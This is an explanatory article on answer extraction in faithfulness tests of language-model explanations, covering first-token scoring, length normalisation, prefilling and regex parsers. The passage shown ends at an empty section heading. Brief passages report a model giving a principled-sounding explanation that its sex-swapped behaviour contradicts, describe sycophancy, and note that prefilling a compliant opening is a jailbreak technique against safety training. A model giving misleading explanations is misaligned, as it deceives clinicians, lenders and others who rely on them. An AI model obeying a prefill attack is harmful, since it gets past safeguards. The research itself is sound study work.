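# Which Output Counts as a Language Model's Decision When Its Explanations Are Tested

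## What it means to test an explanation against a decision

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer a question and then explain its answer. A faithfulness test is an experiment that checks whether the explanation reflects what produced the answer. Such tests matter because people want to use these explanations as evidence. A clinician may read one to find out whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant signs. In the United States, a lender that rejects a loan application must give the applicant its principal reasons, and those reasons must match the real basis of the decision even when a machine learning model made it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) discusses both cases.

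A model's explanation is a piece of text, so it is easier to identify than the model's decision. A language model produces both probabilities and words, and an evaluator has to choose which of them count as its answer. A decision is the answer that an evaluation attributes to the model on a given input, and answer extraction is the procedure that turns the model's output into a decision. Two reasonable procedures can give different decisions on the same question because of how language models generate text.

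### From probabilities to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can choose. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a toy case in which a customer-support system has only four possible next tokens. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.637 for looking up the order, 0.202 for escalating the case, 0.142 for asking for clarification and 0.019 for denying the request.

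A decoding rule picks the next token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so the toy system always looks up the order. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about one run in five escalates the case instead. Temperature changes how concentrated the probabilities are. At 0.5 the top token's probability rises to 0.869, and at 2 it falls to 0.453, but the ranking of the four tokens stays the same.

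The chosen token then joins the text, the model computes a new set of probabilities, and the loop repeats. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product, with one factor for each token given all the tokens before it:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, criticizes most accounts for skipping the step between the distribution and the word. That step makes it hard to identify the model's decision. The model computes the probabilities for the first token before it writes any of the reply, while the finished text is one of many possible sequences of tokens, each chosen from its own distribution. The two can differ even under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. If the most likely first token is "Well", the reply starts there, and the letter of the chosen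 option may appear several sentences later, with a probability that depends on all the text in between.

A tester can record both the text a model generates and the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) generated text greedily and stored the probabilities of the tokens that name those answers.

### Faithful, plausible, and two questions about reasoning

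Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, use the term self-explanation for an explanation that a model writes of its own decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the standard distinction between two separate qualities of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing it is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's decision.

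Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will act on reasons the model never used, which may be the worst outcome. They also argue that human ratings should not be used to evaluate faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

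A recent case shows how much the two properties can differ. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a driving dilemma in which going straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model went straight on, citing the respectable principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the pedestrians, the model swerved, contrary to that principle.

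Faithfulness covers two questions, which Siegel and colleagues separated in the 2024 paper. Explanatory faithfulness is about whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its decision. Causal faithfulness adds the question of whether the decision would have been different if the written reasoning had been different. Only text that comes before the answer can meet this second condition, so the order of writing matters. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes systems that predict and then explain from systems that explain and then predict. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, fits the second pattern, because the model writes it while working towards its final answer.

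Siegel and colleagues give two reasons to measure how well an explanation describes a model's calculation separately from whether the answer depends on that explanation. First, a capable model may solve an easy sum without needing the steps it writes out, so the steps could describe the calculation correctly even though the answer does not depend on them. Second, an answer may depend on a written trace whose words no longer have their ordinary meaning, so a reader learns little from it.

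### The four steps of a test

Nobody can look up the true reasons behind a model's answer. Researchers therefore change something and see whether the answer changes with it, which Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, describe as the common way of testing. With some variation, the procedure goes like this:

1. Obtain a decision from the model.
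2. Obtain an explanation of that decision.
3. Alter the input, or alter the written reasoning.
4. Obtain a second decision and compare it with the first, in the light of the explanation.

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, alter the input by inserting words. One of their items describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument with a symphony orchestra, and asks how the sentence "A tall person in a suit" relates to that description. The model answered "neutral", meaning that the sentence might or might not be true. With the word "blue" inserted before "suit", the answer became "contradiction". The explanation that came with the new answer was that a man is not a tall person. It left out the one word that had changed the decision, so the researchers counted it as unfaithful. (In this version the explanation on trial is the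 one the model writes after the alteration, so step 2 happens again at the end.)

Mayne and colleagues replace the inserted word with a real neighbouring case, such as a second patient whose record differs in at most two features. Another model then predicts the second decision, once with the explanation and once without it. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations improved the predictions for every model tested. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the second decision wrong.

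To test causal faithfulness, the tester alters the model's written reasoning. Parcalabescu and Frank illustrate one such test, by Lanham and colleagues, with the question of what 3! equals. The tester changes the working so that 1×2×3 comes to 8, then asks for the final answer. If the model still answers 6, its answer did not depend on the altered step.

Researchers disagree about how much such a test can establish. Atanasova and colleagues say that a failure counts against an explanation, but that a pass does not prove it faithful, because the search may have missed the words that mattered. Parcalabescu and Frank go further, arguing that the tests measure only whether a model is consistent with itself, because they compare outputs with outputs. A model could pass even if it used unrelated internal processes to answer and to explain. Siegel and colleagues reply that if changing the input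 changes the output, the tester has learned something true about how the model reaches its answer, namely that it depends on the changed part. The reply seems right, but it assumes that the output that changed was the model's decision.

That assumption rests on answer extraction, which happens at steps 1 and 4. Shanklin and colleagues make this explicit for explanations that rank or select parts of the input. In their formal account, an evaluation accesses the model only through a score, such as the probability of the predicted class, taken once on the original input and once on the altered one. The same applies to free-text explanations. If a tester reads the first decision from the text and the second from the probabilities, the decision can appear to change after the alteration (a label flip) even though the model's behaviour has not changed.

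Using the same procedure both times removes that error, but the second decision can still be harder to interpret than the first. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that altered inputs often look unnatural and can trigger a refusal. The tester must then decide whether a non-answer, a reply that selects none of the options, counts as a change. The second decision can also be affected by the earlier conversation. Madsen and colleagues, who test an edited CV on a hiring question, therefore get it in a new session, because a model that has just read a request for the opposite answer may simply give that answer. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) does the same.

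### One loan application, three decisions

In a hypothetical case, a bank asks a model whether to approve a loan (option A) or refuse it (option B). The applicant has a steady job, a long history with the bank and large existing debts. The model's reply begins with "Sure", followed by an argument that the applicant already owes too much, so the answer is B.

A tester who reads the text records B. Another tester looks at the probabilities for the first token of the reply. The most likely token is "Sure", which can't serve as a decision, so this tester compares only the two option letters and finds that A is more likely than B. A third tester opens a new conversation, asks for only the classification and allows "unknown" as a reply. The model returns "unknown".

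None of the three is wrong. The text is what a loan officer would see. The letter probabilities show which answer was more likely before the model wrote anything. The question in the separate prompt is slightly different, because it lets the model avoid choosing and the original did not.

We can test the explanation that the debts were the reason by deleting them from the application. Suppose the new reply argues for A, A is still the likelier letter, and the separate prompt still returns "unknown".

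| Where the tester reads the decision | With the debts | Without the debts | Result for "because of the debts" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | B | A | Pass |
| Likelier letter as first token | A | A | Fail |
| Separate prompt allowing "unknown" | unknown | unknown | Fail, or no result if the tester discards non-answers |

The model and the explanation are the same in every row. In the middle row, the explanation justifies a refusal, but the recorded decision is an approval. A tester who stores only the labels would miss the mismatch and report an unfaithful explanation, when the explanation and the decision actually belong to different answers.

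The first-token reading can also be the more lenient one. Suppose the tester leaves the debts in and inserts the word "salaried" before "employee". The reply now argues for A, citing the applicant's history with the bank but not the salary, and A is the likelier letter both before and after the insertion. If the decision is read from the text, it flipped and the explanation left out the word that flipped it, so the explanation is unfaithful. The test would find no fault with the same explanation if the decision were read from the letters, because the likelier letter never changed.

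Only the loan in this example is invented. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token readings with text answers in instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training in following requests. The first-token readings badly misrepresented the text answers, and the paper highlights sensitive topics, where models are likely to refuse, as a particular concern.

### Why average accuracy cannot settle the matter

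One possible way to choose a reading is to check that its accuracy is close to that of the others. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports accuracy on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Gemma-7b-Inst scored 30.2% when read by its first token and 50.8% when read by its text, a clear sign that the two readings differ. Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2 scored 53.2% and 53.6%, so by this check its two readings appear to agree.

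Similar accuracy does not show that two readings of a model's decisions agree, because they can be right equally often on different questions. With scores of 53.2% and 53.6% on the same set, two readings must both be right on at least 6.8% of the questions, but they could disagree on all the others. They could also agree on as many as 99.6%. The two averages are not enough to tell these cases apart, partly because accuracy counts all wrong answers the same, even when the readings pick different wrong options.

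This may do little harm when the goal is to rank models on an exam. A faithfulness test, however, compares one explanation with one decision, so Madsen and colleagues judge each observation separately. Wrong answers matter as much as right ones, since they too have causes, and Jacovi and Goldberg advise against consulting the correct answers when evaluating faithfulness. A tester needs to know whether two readings give the same decision on the same item, both before and after the alteration. Accuracy on an ordinary benchmark covers only the original questions, but half of the decisions in a faithfulness test come from altered ones.

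## Comparing the probabilities of the possible answers

A tester can read a decision from a model's probabilities without interpreting any text. The tester lists the possible answers, scores each one by its probability as a continuation of the prompt, and records the answer with the highest score. This always produces a decision, even when the model would have refused to answer. The decision depends on how the tester writes the answers and how the score accounts for their length.

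### Scoring letters and scoring whole answers

First-token scoring needs the least computation. The prompt lists the options with letters and usually ends with "Answer:", and the tester compares the probabilities of the letters as the next token:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in \{A,B,C,D\}} P(a \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt. The comparison leaves out every other token, so the decision is the same whether the letters together have 99% of the probability or 1%.

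The tester can instead score the full text of each answer. If answer $i$ consists of the tokens $w_{i,1}, \dots, w_{i,n_i}$, its score is the sum of their log-probabilities:

$$S_i = \sum_{t=1}^{n_i} \log P(w_{i,t} \mid x, w_{i,1}, \dots, w_{i,t-1})$$

This is the logarithm of the whole answer's probability, so it ranks the answers in the same order as the probability. Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one, so longer answers tend to score lower. Many evaluations therefore divide the sum by the number of tokens, which gives $S_i / n_i$.

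Suppose option A has two tokens with probabilities 0.3 and 0.5, and option B has five tokens with a probability of 0.6 each.

| Score | Option A | Option B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.150 | 0.078 | A |
| Summed log-probability | −1.90 | −2.55 | A |
| Sum divided by number of tokens | −0.95 | −0.51 | B |

The sum measures how likely the model is to write exactly that answer, and A is about twice as likely as B. The average measures how predictable the individual tokens are, and B's tokens are more predictable on average. A long answer can score well on the average just because its later tokens are easy to predict from its earlier ones, as "States" is after "United".

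EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* explains that the average also depends on the tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens. Suppose another model gives option A the same total probability of 0.15 but splits it into four tokens. A's average rises to −0.47, above B's −0.51, so the decision changes back to A even though neither answer has become more or less likely. EleutherAI, a research group that maintains a widely used evaluation program, therefore divides by the number of bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokeniser.

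Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that dividing by length frequently replaces a bias towards short answers with a bias towards long ones. The paper proposes instead computing the probability of each answer under an explicit assumption about how long answers tend to be. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) found that, in models that take images as well as text, length normalisation helped when the shorter option was correct and hurt when the longer one was. This is the opposite of what the example above suggests, so a tester should check whether a correction favours shorter or longer answers before relying on it.

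Testers who write the options themselves can avoid the problem by giving every option the same number of tokens, because the sum and the average then always pick the same answer. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), which studies what models can report about the numerical precision they run at, uses candidate answers of equal token length, such as "16-bit".

Whether and how the prompt lists the options also matters. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats. A cloze prompt contains only the question, and the tester scores the full answers. A multiple-choice prompt lists the options with letters, and the tester scores the letters. A hybrid prompt lists the options without letters, and the tester scores the full answers. The researchers judged each format by how steadily scores rose during training, how far above chance they ended,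 and how stable the ranking of models was.

In models with 2 billion parameters, the cloze format won 76% of its comparisons and the multiple-choice format won 20%. In three larger models, the figures were 61% and 38%. Small models seem not to have learned to connect an answer with its letter yet. All of these were base models, which have had no training in following requests, and the criteria measure how useful a format's signal is during training, not how closely it matches what a model would write.

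### Several wordings for one answer

Scoring the full text of each answer creates a problem that scoring answer letters mostly avoids. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water and must choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The sensible choice is the whirlpool bath, but a model may put much of its probability on "bathtub", which isn't on the list. Because probabilities add up to one, this leaves less for "whirlpool bath", and "puddle" may score highest.

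Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing the probability of each answer by its probability after a short, neutral prompt:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \frac{P(y_i \mid x)}{P(y_i \mid x_{\text{neutral}})}$$

For everyday-knowledge questions like this one, the neutral prompt is "? the answer is:". The ratio measures how much the question raises the probability of an answer, so a phrase no longer ranks low just because it is rare. The method is a version of pointwise mutual information.

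No scoring rule was best on every dataset. The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, was 33.2% with the plain probability, 43.8% with the average log-probability and 58.0% with the ratio. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the best continuation of a passage, its accuracy was 57.6%, 77.2% and 53.5% under the same three rules. The model's probabilities were the same in each case, so the differences come entirely from the scoring.

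Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competing wordings could have changed a decision. They add up the probabilities of all listed answers. Whatever is left over could, at worst, belong entirely to other wordings of the runner-up. Competition therefore cannot matter if

$$1 - \sum_i P(y_i \mid x) < P(y_{\text{top}} \mid x) - P(y_{\text{second}} \mid x)$$

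If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, 0.10 remains. Adding all of that to "puddle" would raise it to only 0.45, still below 0.55.

Listing the options in the prompt mostly removes the problem. When the prompt also included two solved examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of instruction-tuned models' decisions on each of three datasets. But accuracy did not always rise when probability was concentrated on the listed answers, and for two base models, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, it fell substantially.

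In a faithfulness test, competing wordings can produce a label flip that has nothing to do with the model's judgement. Suppose the tester in the loan example scores the words "approve" and "refuse", and alters the application by adding that another bank declined the applicant last year. The numbers here are invented:

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| approve | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| refuse | 0.40 | 0.30 |
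| decline (not scored) | 0.15 | 0.28 |

The recorded decision changes from "refuse" to "approve", even though the total probability of turning the applicant down rises from 0.55 to 0.58. The check by Wiegreffe and colleagues would flag both decisions as unsafe, because the probability left for other words is larger than the difference between the probabilities of the two scored words.

### The space before the letter

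Even a single letter can correspond to more than one token. In the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3.1, "D" on its own is token 35, while "D" with a space in front is token 423. Some published evaluations put the space at the end of the prompt and score the bare letter, while others leave it out of the prompt and score the letter with the space in front.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two conventions on 15 models. Scoring the letter together with its space raised every model's accuracy on MMLU, by 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points, and changed which model ranked first. On HellaSwag, the difference for Qwen 2.5 72B was more than 11 points. The difference disappeared when the researchers labelled the options with numbers, because the tokeniser they tested always separates a space from a digit. A faithfulness test should use the same convention before and after the alteration, since the convention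 is part of how the model's answer is read.

### How often first tokens and text disagree

*My Answer is C* compared first-token readings with text answers in six models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. The questions came from MMLU and from OpinionQA, a collection of American survey questions, which supplied 414 questions about public issues. The researchers used four instructions. The loosest asked the model to select one option, two stricter ones asked it to give only a single letter or to start with one, and the last added an example of the format. Each model received each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time.

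On MMLU, with the instruction to give only a single letter, the results were:

| Model | Decisions that differ | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from first token | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b-Chat | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% | 6.1 |
| Llama2-13b-Chat | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% | 7.4 |
| Llama2-70b-Chat | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% | 1.7 |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% | 0.8 |
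| Mistral-7b-Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7b-Instruct | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% | 0.4 |

For Llama2-7b-Chat, the two readings gave different decisions on more than half of the questions. The Mistral v0.2 result is more important for faithfulness testing because the readings disagreed on about one question in ten even though their accuracy differed by only 0.4 points.

If the readings also disagree on 10.2% of the altered questions in a faithfulness test, then between 10.2% and 20.4% of the test items contain at least one decision that depends on the reading. The results for those items could change with the reading, but *My Answer is C* did not score any explanations, so it doesn't show how many would.

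Refusals caused many of the mismatches on OpinionQA, where the mismatch rate for the Llama 2 models ranged from 66.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest. The smallest refused about half of the questions. First-token scoring registers a refusal only if the prompt lists "Refused" as an option and that option's letter has the highest probability, so it misses refusals that a model writes in its own words. On MMLU, Llama2-7b-Chat refused every question in the subject "moral scenarios", but first-token scoring still assigned it an answer to each one.

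Stricter instructions reduced the mismatch for most models but did not remove it, and including an example of the answer format often made it worse. When the prompt included this example, which ended with "Answer: C", first-token scoring picked C about 85% of the time for Llama2-70b-Chat, compared with 32% when the instruction was to start with a single letter. The text answers to the same prompts were spread much more evenly across the options.

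The researchers also used entropy to measure how much the answers varied across the ten orders. Entropy is zero when the answer never changes. With the loosest instruction, the entropy for Llama2-7b-Chat was 1.19 for first tokens and 0.41 for text. Text was at least as consistent as first tokens for every model except Mixtral, whose entropy was 0.52 for first tokens and 0.68 for text. Some of text's advantage may come from refusals, because a model that refuses a question in all ten orders counts as perfectly consistent.

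A follow-up by the same group, *Look at the Text*, found a 56.8% mismatch for Gemma-7b-Inst, a Google model, and traced part of the problem to how replies begin. Gemma usually starts by repeating "Answer:", and Llama 2 starts with a space. Reading the third token for Gemma and the second for Llama 2 made the decisions slightly more stable, but still less stable than the text answers.

Both papers compared text only with single tokens. *Anosognosia in LLMs* cites this kind of mismatch as a reason to sum log-probabilities over whole answers instead. That is a sensible precaution, but the mismatch studies did not test whether these sums agree better with the text.

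### Writing the start of the reply for the model

A common remedy in more recent work is prefilling, in which the tester inserts a phrase such as "The correct option is:" at the start of the model's reply and reads the letter probabilities right after it. The model processes the phrase as text it has already written, so a letter becomes a likely next token. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) describes the same method for simulating survey respondents with models.

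Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, tested output prefilling on eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They wanted to fix two faults of first-token scoring. The most likely first token is often not an option letter. Sometimes it is a letter but doesn't indicate the model's choice, like the article "A" in "A possible answer could be C".

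In newer models, the most likely first token was still often not a valid answer letter. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was valid on only 9.5% of MMLU questions, and prefilling the opening of the answer raised this to 99.3%. Prefilling raised the share from 85.9% to 97.0% for Qwen-2-7B, but only from 10.7% to 41.2% for Phi-4-14B, so it does not guarantee a letter.

The letter probabilities can be informative even when another token is far more likely. When the researchers compared only the letters, Llama-3.1-8B was right on 63.1% of MMLU questions without prefilling and on 68.4% with it. Prefilling raised the average accuracy of all eight models over 14 benchmarks, by between 1.8 and 25.9 points. Asking the model in the prompt to answer only with one of the options was less reliable. It raised the MMLU accuracy of Gemma-2-9B from 33.9% to 70.2%, close to the 72.1% with prefilling, but lowered that of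 Mistral-Nemo-12B from 65.1% to 58.1%.

Cappelletti and colleagues also found that prefilled decisions were about as accurate as answers extracted from free text. This is limited evidence that the two methods agree, because they can be similarly accurate and still produce many different decisions, as in the Mistral v0.2 figures.

Prefilling also changes the situation that the tester is measuring. The technique comes from attacks on safety training, in which a compliant opening such as "Sure! Here's the answer:" gets a model to do what it would otherwise refuse. Prefilling can therefore make a model choose an answer when it would have refused to. In the loan example, a prefilled opening would remove "Sure" and also the argument about the applicant's debts that came before the letter B in the original reply. If the tester takes the explanation from an ordinary reply and the decision from a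 prefilled one, the explanation may not apply to that decision.

### Letting the reasoning finish first

When a model writes a reasoning trace before it answers, the probabilities of the answer letters at the start of its reply reflect an answer given without reasoning. A two-phase method avoids this by generating the trace first and then measuring the letter probabilities.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, use this method to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe. They ask a question with and without a remark such as "I think it's B" and compare the decisions, much as a faithfulness test does. The prompt tells the model to end its reply with four hash signs and a letter. Two of their models, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-30B, go through these steps:

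1. The model reasons at temperature 0, for up to 2,048 tokens, and the program stops it when it writes the hash signs.
2. The program closes the reasoning if the model has not done so, and adds the hash signs.
3. The program reads the log-probabilities of the option letters at the next position and records the highest.

The probability read in step 3 is conditional on one particular trace. If $r$ stands for a trace, the overall probability that the model will answer $a$ is

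$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

The two-phase method measures $P(a \mid x, r)$ for a single reasoning trace $r$. This suits a test of whether the answer fits the trace, since both come from the same run. The method does not measure how often a different trace would have led to a different letter. If the model uses up its 2,048 tokens before it has finished reasoning, the added hash signs force an answer.

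The third model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, writes its reasoning and its final answer in separate channels. This leaves no clean place to insert the hash signs, so Han and colleagues searched its final text for the answer instead. This doesn't affect comparisons of gpt-oss-20b before and after training, but it could partly explain a difference between gpt-oss-20b and the other two models.

Some evidence suggests that letter probabilities are less fragile after reasoning. In *Mind the Gap*, changing how the space was treated moved Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU accuracy from 61.5% to 63.9% when the model answered immediately. When it reasoned first, the figures were 69.6% and 70.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers attribute this to the answer being easier to extract once the reasoning has led up to it.

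### When the interface hides the probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can see the probability of every token. Companies that offer models over the internet often show less, which is why *Mind the Gap* covered only open-weight models. They often return only the 20 most likely tokens at each position. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning that uses fables, found that the answer letters were consistently among the 20 that OpenAI's interface returned for GPT-4o. Prefilling the start of the answer makes the letters more likely to appear there. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) closes the model's reasoning, opens a structured answer field, and reads whichever answer letters are in the top 20.

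A partial list of the most likely tokens identifies the decision as long as it contains at least one option letter. Every token on the list is at least as likely as every token missing from it, so the most likely letter on the list is also the most likely letter overall. Han and colleagues give missing letters a log-probability of minus infinity, and this cannot change which letter ranks highest.

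The missing values matter more when the tester wants to know how probable each answer was. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which simulates answers to surveys about values, estimates them from the probability left over after all 20 tokens. It divides this remainder $r$ equally among the $K$ missing options, but gives none of them more than the least likely option on the list:

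$$\tilde{p} = \min\left(\frac{r}{K},\; p_{\text{lowest listed option}}\right)$$

Suppose the list shows A at 0.50, B at 0.20, C at 0.04 and other words totalling 0.20. That leaves 0.06, and the method gives the missing option D 0.04, the same as C. D's real probability could be much smaller. If the list contains no usable option, the method treats all options as equally likely. Equal probabilities may be acceptable when averaging over a survey, but they don't identify a decision, so a faithfulness test should record a non-answer or read the text.

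Scoring full answers is harder with such an interface. The tester needs the log-probability of every token in every candidate, including candidates the model would never write, and some of those tokens may not be in a list of the 20 most likely. Some interfaces solve this problem by scoring text that the tester supplies.

If an interface returns no probabilities, the tester can estimate them by generating many replies at a temperature of 1 and counting the answers. Distinguishing two answers with similar probabilities takes many replies. With 100 replies, the estimate for an answer whose true probability is 0.5 has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The tester also has to read each reply to work out which option it gives.

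## Parsing the answer out of free text

Evaluators can read a few hundred replies by hand, but a faithfulness test can produce many thousands. Most therefore use a parser, which is a rule, a trained classifier or a second language model that finds the answer in free text. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) defines this step as a function from model outputs to a question's options. Taken literally, this definition requires a decision for every reply, even one that selects no option.

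A parser may fail to find an answer in a reply, which lowers the parse rate (the share of replies from which it extracts an answer). It may also extract an answer that the reply doesn't give, an error that doesn't lower the parse rate.

### A cascade of patterns

The simplest parser is a regular expression, or regex, a pattern that describes a set of strings. The expression `answer is \(?([A-J])\)?` matches "answer is" followed by a capital letter from A to J, with or without parentheses, and returns the letter. Because models word their answers in many ways, testers usually ask them to end their replies in a fixed format and try several patterns in order, applying each one to the replies that the earlier ones missed.

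*MMLU-Pro* (2024), a benchmark of difficult exam questions with up to ten options each, uses this cascade:

1. The solved examples in the prompt end with "The answer is (X)", and the first pattern extracts the letter from replies that end the same way.
2. If that fails, a backup pattern covers other wordings.
3. If both patterns fail, the program chooses an option at random.

Before resorting to the random choice, some evaluation scripts take the last standalone capital letter that could name an option. The table shows what a cascade with this extra step would record for six invented replies if the backup pattern matches "Answer:" followed by a letter. Option F in this example is "vitamin D".

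| End of the reply | Step that gives the decision | Recorded decision | Answer in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer is (C)." | First pattern | C | C |
| "Answer: C" | Backup pattern | C | C |
| "At first the answer is B, but the units are wrong, so it must be E." | First pattern | B | E |
| "The missing nutrient is vitamin D." | Last capital letter | D | F |
| "Two options fit equally well, and I cannot choose." | Last capital letter | I | None |
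| "It depends on facts that the question leaves out." | Random choice | Any of the ten | None |

In the fifth row, the parser reads the pronoun "I" as a choice of the ninth option. In the third row, the most trusted pattern produces the error, so the tester gets no sign that anything went wrong.

Choosing a random option when a reply can't be parsed has little effect on an accuracy score. With ten options, about one failed reply in ten counts as correct by luck, and the tester can subtract that. The effect on a faithfulness test is much larger, because the test compares the decisions on the same item before and after an alteration. If either decision is chosen at random, the two will differ about 90% of the time, and the item will appear to flip.

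When their patterns fail, which was rare, Nowak and colleagues take the last sentence of the reply and pick the option closest to it in meaning, according to a small model that measures sentence similarity. They describe picking an option at random as the standard fallback. Unlike a random pick, their method uses something the language model wrote. But some option is always the closest, even to "I cannot choose", so the method still assigns decisions to replies that contain none.

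### How often patterns fail

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, ran 36 open-weight models on 15 benchmarks. They told each model to conclude with "Final answer:" and its answer, and applied a regex that captured whatever followed those words. These are the percentages of replies in which the regex found nothing, for six of the models:

| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH |
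|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 3B | 21.8 | 47.4 | 32.4 | 1.3 | 20.2 |
| Llama-3 8B | 2.6 | 16.1 | 25.2 | 1.2 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.9 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 25.4 | 92.1 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 1.6 | 17.4 | 51.1 | 1.3 | 15.8 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.1 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.1 | 4.3 | 7.8 | 0.6 | 6.3 |

GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, GSM8K of school arithmetic problems and MATH of competition problems. Larger models usually followed the format better, but Llama-3 70B failed to follow it on 92.1% of MATH, far more often than the 3B version. Harder benchmarks also tended to have more failures. The limit of 2,048 tokens per reply probably contributed, since no parser can recover an answer from a reply that is cut off before its final line.

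Qwen-3 32B has one of the best parse rates in the table, yet the regex method underestimated its accuracy on MMLU by 27.9 points. Nearly all of the loss occurred when the program compared the text the regex had captured with the correct letter. For example, a reply that ends "Final answer: B) 12 metres" satisfies the regex, but the captured text is not an exact match for "B". Across the multiple-choice benchmarks, errors like this moved Qwen-3 32B down about 18 places in a ranking of the 36 models.

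A comparison with human readers gives a similar picture. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a European language model, tested three other models on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. A human annotator marked whether each of the 1,200 answers matched the correct one. On GSM8K, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy by regex | Accuracy by model judges | Accuracy by human reader |
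|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57% | 92.3% | 92% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 59% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 82% | 93% | 93% |

The judges were three large language models, whose verdicts the researchers averaged. The prompt had asked for "the answer is X", but models put answers in bold, italics or boxes that the regex didn't cover. On MMLU, Gemma scored 80% and Qwen 79% under the regex, but the human reader gave them 80% and 85%, which reversed their ranking. The regex put Gemma ahead by only one question in a hundred, so the reversal is weak evidence, much weaker than the 35-point gap for Llama on GSM8K.

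A regex can also work perfectly. For Gemma, it agreed with the human reader on every question from MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, while the model judges disagreed with the reader on some MMLU-Pro questions. Whether a regex is good enough depends on the model and the task, so a check on one model doesn't show that it will work on another.

The most extreme gap comes from *When the Ruler is Broken*, in which Garware and Zisad (2026) trained a small model with 1.1 billion parameters to name the type and severity of threats in security logs. Their strict parser searched for a field called "THREAT_TYPE", but the model wrote "Threat Type", so the parser discarded every prediction of threat type and reported an accuracy of 0%. A more tolerant parser gave 76% on the same 50 outputs. Accuracy for severity was 58% under both parsers, because the model's name for that field differed only in capitalisation,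 which the strict parser ignored.

Besides accepting the other spelling, the tolerant parser mapped detailed labels to broader categories, such as a particular kind of SQL injection to "SQL injection". Garware and Zisad did not measure how often this turned a wrong prediction into a right one. The result covers one model and 50 logs, so 76 points can't be taken as the typical size of the problem. A score of 0% is also easier to notice than the effect of a parser missing 5% of replies.

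A stricter instruction can make the answer easier to parse, but it can also change the answer. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues told the models to write only the final answer, average accuracy on GSM8K fell from 73.6% to 43.1%, because the models could no longer work through the problem first.

### Trained classifiers and second models

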